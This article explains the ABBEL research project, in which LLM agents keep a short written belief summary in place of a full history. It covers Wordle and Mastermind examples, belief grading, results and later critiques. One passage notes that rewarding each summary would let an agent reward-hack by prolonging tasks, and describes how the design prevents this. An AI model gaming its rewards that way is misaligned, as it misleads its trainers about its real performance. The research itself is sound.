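Lidayan's next project applied the idea of accumulated knowledge to agents built on language models. Before each new action, such an agent usually rereads a transcript of everything it has done and seen. The transcript grows with every step, so rereading it takes more and more computation. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan and colleagues replace the transcript with a belief state, a short written summary of what the agent currently takes to be true about its task. BAMDPs also include accumulated knowledge in the agent's state, but they keep the whole history.

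Lidayan and Jakob Bjorner, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, contributed equally as first authors. Their coauthors are Kartik Goyal, also of Georgia Tech, Alane Suhr of Berkeley, and Satvik Golechha, an independent researcher. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. The name comes from the first version's subtitle, *LLM Agents Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language*, which Lidayan and colleagues also used at NeurIPS 2025. The revision's subtitle is *Learning Natural-Language Belief States for Memory-Efficient Interaction*.

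### One step in Wordle

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is trying to guess the word GUARD. The model's current summary records that the word contains R, but not as its second letter, and does not contain C, O, N or Y.

The model reads the rules and this summary, and guesses STARE. The game marks A and R as correctly placed and S, T and E as absent from the word. In a separate call, the model receives the old summary, its guess and the feedback, and writes a new summary: A is third, R is fourth, and the word contains none of C, O, N, Y, S, T or E. For its next guess, it sees only the rules and the new summary, not its earlier guesses or the feedback on them.

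In principle, an agent can rely on a summary without choosing worse actions. Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that an exact belief state, which gives the probability of everything that might be true, is enough for choosing the best action. But a language model's summary only approximates such a state, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Tests on existing models

The team first tried the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, without training them further. Each model attempted 40 tasks in each of five settings. Wordle and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a four-digit code, require careful reasoning. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the model asks questions to identify a hidden topic or city. In Customer Service, it diagnoses a fault from a customer's answers.

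Most summaries stayed short. By step 20, they averaged 21% of the length of the full history for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. Success rates often fell compared with the same model reading the full history, by up to 50% for V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini. But Gemini also compressed the history the least. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it copied out every answer, and its summaries grew longer than the history they replaced.

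The team read the summaries and traced many of the losses to missing or wrong information that the model carried forward. Some errors came from faulty reasoning, such as assuming that a code could not repeat a digit, and others from false recall of earlier turns. In one Mastermind game, the code was 4518 and R1 had just guessed 4517, which put three digits in the right place. Its summary listed 4518, 4527 and 4537 as the remaining possible codes. Without the full history to check, R1 then relied on feedback from an earlier guess that it had never made, concluded that the 7 was correct, and ruled out 4518.

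The summaries also saved R1 some work. With the full history, it often began by working out what had been established so far, which a summary made unnecessary. In settings where its success rate was about the same either way, R1 wrote 24% less reasoning per step under ABBEL, even though the method calls the model twice. Gemini, however, wrote 48% more reasoning per step.

Newer models have superseded all three. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The losses that Lidayan and colleagues measured may therefore be a poor guide to how current models would perform.

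### Grading the summaries

The team then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better summaries. Rewarding only the final result gives little guidance, because a lost game does not show which summary was at fault. It also does not encourage shorter summaries.

Adding a reward for every good summary invites the reward hacking that Lidayan studied in *BAMDP Shaping*, because an agent could collect more of these rewards by taking longer to finish. The team made summary writing a separate exercise, which they call belief grading, rather than converting the rewards into a BAMPF. After each game, the training program returns to every point where the agent updated its summary and has it write another from the same information. A grader scores both versions, and training reinforces the better one. The grades do not count towards the reward for playing, so the agent gains no extra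 reward by prolonging the game.

What counts as a good summary depends on the task, and the team built two graders:

- **For a combination lock**, a program works out exactly which characters are still possible in each position. The summary scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Another language model first converts the summary into a list that the program can compare.
- **For a coding task**, where no exact answer exists, the score is log *p*(reply | old summary, action, new summary). This measures how well the agent's own model could predict the user's last reply from the new summary and what came before. If the user has just explained that a review containing "MUST BUY!" earns five points, a summary that records this rule makes the reply easier to predict.

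The coding grader can work in almost any task, but it rewards the agent for keeping whatever the user said, whether or not it matters.

Another method, the peak belief penalty, discourages long summaries. It takes the longest summary from each attempt and subtracts 0.01 from the training signal for every token (a short piece of text, often a whole word) above the batch average. It targets the longest summary because that summary's length determines how much memory the agent needs. The penalty applies only when summaries exceed 400 tokens, and its effect shrinks as they get shorter. The team found these precautions important because overly compressed summaries badly hurt performance.

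### Results after training

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of task. The first was Combination Lock, a version of Wordle in which the agent guesses a code of three different characters. The team trained the agent on digits and tested it on 16 letters, which allow 3,360 possible codes. It made 9.7 wrong guesses on average with the full history, 10.8 with ABBEL and 9.0 with ABBEL and belief grading.

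Two examples from the training run show the improvement. Early on, the lock's feedback showed that 1 and 2 were not in the code, but the agent wrote that the first character could be 1 or 2. Near the end, the agent had noted in its summary that 2 could not be in third place. When the feedback showed that 2 was in the code but not in first place, the agent correctly concluded that 2 must be in second place.

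The graded agent did better than the agent with the full history, but this does not show that a summary is better than a complete record. The full-history agent's beliefs were not graded, and grading might have helped it too. The grader also had to know exactly what the agent should believe, which is rarely possible outside a puzzle.

In the coding task, which was closer to practical work, the agent received a vague description of a Python function and could ask a simulated user up to ten questions before submitting its code. Its code passed 51.9% of the hidden tests with the full history, 45.5% with ABBEL, and 47.9% with belief grading.

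In the introduction, Lidayan and colleagues write that grading cut the gap with full history from 21% to 8%. The 8% fits these results, since 47.9 is 7.7% below 51.9, but the 21% does not. Without grading, ABBEL was only 12% below full history on the same measure. It was about 20% behind on a different measure, the share of tasks where the code passed every test. The 21% may instead describe ABBEL halfway through training, though they do not report that result.

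The clearer benefit of grading in this task is faster learning. The graded agent needed half as many training steps, which took 12 hours instead of 20 on the same hardware. In the first version of the paper, the graded agent passed 45.6% of tests after 50 steps and the ungraded one 38.4%. After 100 steps, the ungraded agent had caught up, with 46.6% against 45.8%.

### Comparison with MEM1

The third task was to answer several questions by searching a collection of documents. The team compared ABBEL with MEM1, a method by Zijian Zhou and colleagues that also replaces the history with text the model writes. MEM1 carries forward all of the model's reasoning, so penalizing the length of its memory would also discourage reasoning, whereas ABBEL keeps memory and reasoning separate.

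The agents trained on pairs of questions, and the team then tested them on up to 16 at once. The table gives the average number of correct answers. Peak tokens are the most text the model handled at any one step in the 16-question test.

| Method | Correct out of 2 | Correct out of 8 | Correct out of 16 | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 2.69 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
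| ABBEL | 0.73 | 2.34 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL with length penalty | 0.67 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 729 |

The paper's headline result, that ABBEL outperformed MEM1 by 40% with 67% of the memory, comes from the test with 16 questions and includes the length penalty. With two questions, MEM1 did slightly better. Even the best agent answered fewer than a quarter of the 16 questions correctly.

A lower peak can also come with more computation. The version of ABBEL with the penalty read about 1,800 tokens per step, compared with 1,380 for MEM1, because ABBEL calls the model twice at each step. The two wrote similar numbers of tokens.

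Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests ran for at most 20 steps. The work that motivates the method, such as software development and scientific research, can take hundreds or thousands. Over that many steps, a summary would save far more memory, but an early mistake could also affect more steps. The researchers suggest updating the summary less often to save computation, and combining it with an external store of records that the agent can search.

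### Objections in later work

Two later papers dispute the use of plain summaries, though neither tests ABBEL. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that ABBEL discards uncertainty by reducing a range of possibilities to a single best guess. In their system, one model writes a list of claims and labels each on a seven-point scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another model uses the list to choose actions.

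The finer labels did help. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", average success in three text games fell from 72.8% to 68.3% with one small model and from 79.3% to 65.3% with another. Plain summaries did much worse, at 39.4% and 45.3%. However, the model that wrote those summaries was frozen while the other model learned, whereas ABBEL trains its model to write summaries. Freezing the model that wrote labelled claims also cut success sharply, to 51.3% and 56.7%, so much of the gap came from not training the model that wrote the summaries.

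The description of ABBEL is also too strong. R1's summary in the Mastermind game listed several possible codes, so the method allows an agent to keep track of alternatives. It does not require the agent to do so, or to record how likely each one is.

Ding and colleagues object that an agent which keeps rewriting a text summary will eventually lose evidence or drop a possibility too soon. Their system, LAMB, stores its memory as lists of numbers, with one part for shared evidence and others for competing hypotheses. In simulated science tasks, LAMB succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for PABU, a method that uses text summaries. In household tasks, about a fifth of PABU's actions repeated something that had recently failed, while LAMB never did this. The researchers say this is because a text summary often records that the agent tried something but not that it failed.

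ABBEL plausibly has this weakness too, although belief grading is meant to reduce this kind of omission. LAMB also gives up the readability of written summaries. Lidayan and colleagues found R1's false memory in the Mastermind game by reading what it had written, which they could not have done with a list of numbers.

### Her position in December 2026

It is unclear whether Lidayan has finished her PhD. She gives 2026 as the expected year on her web page, but the newest paper there is from 2023, so the page may be out of date. The most recent evidence with a date is the revised version of *ABBEL*, which gives her affiliation as Berkeley. It cites a web page the team consulted on 22 April 2026, so the revision dates from then or later.

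The Hertz Foundation also lists her as a PhD student at CHAI, but the profile is weak evidence of her current position because it is undated and contains placeholder text. No dissertation or new post had been found by December 2026.
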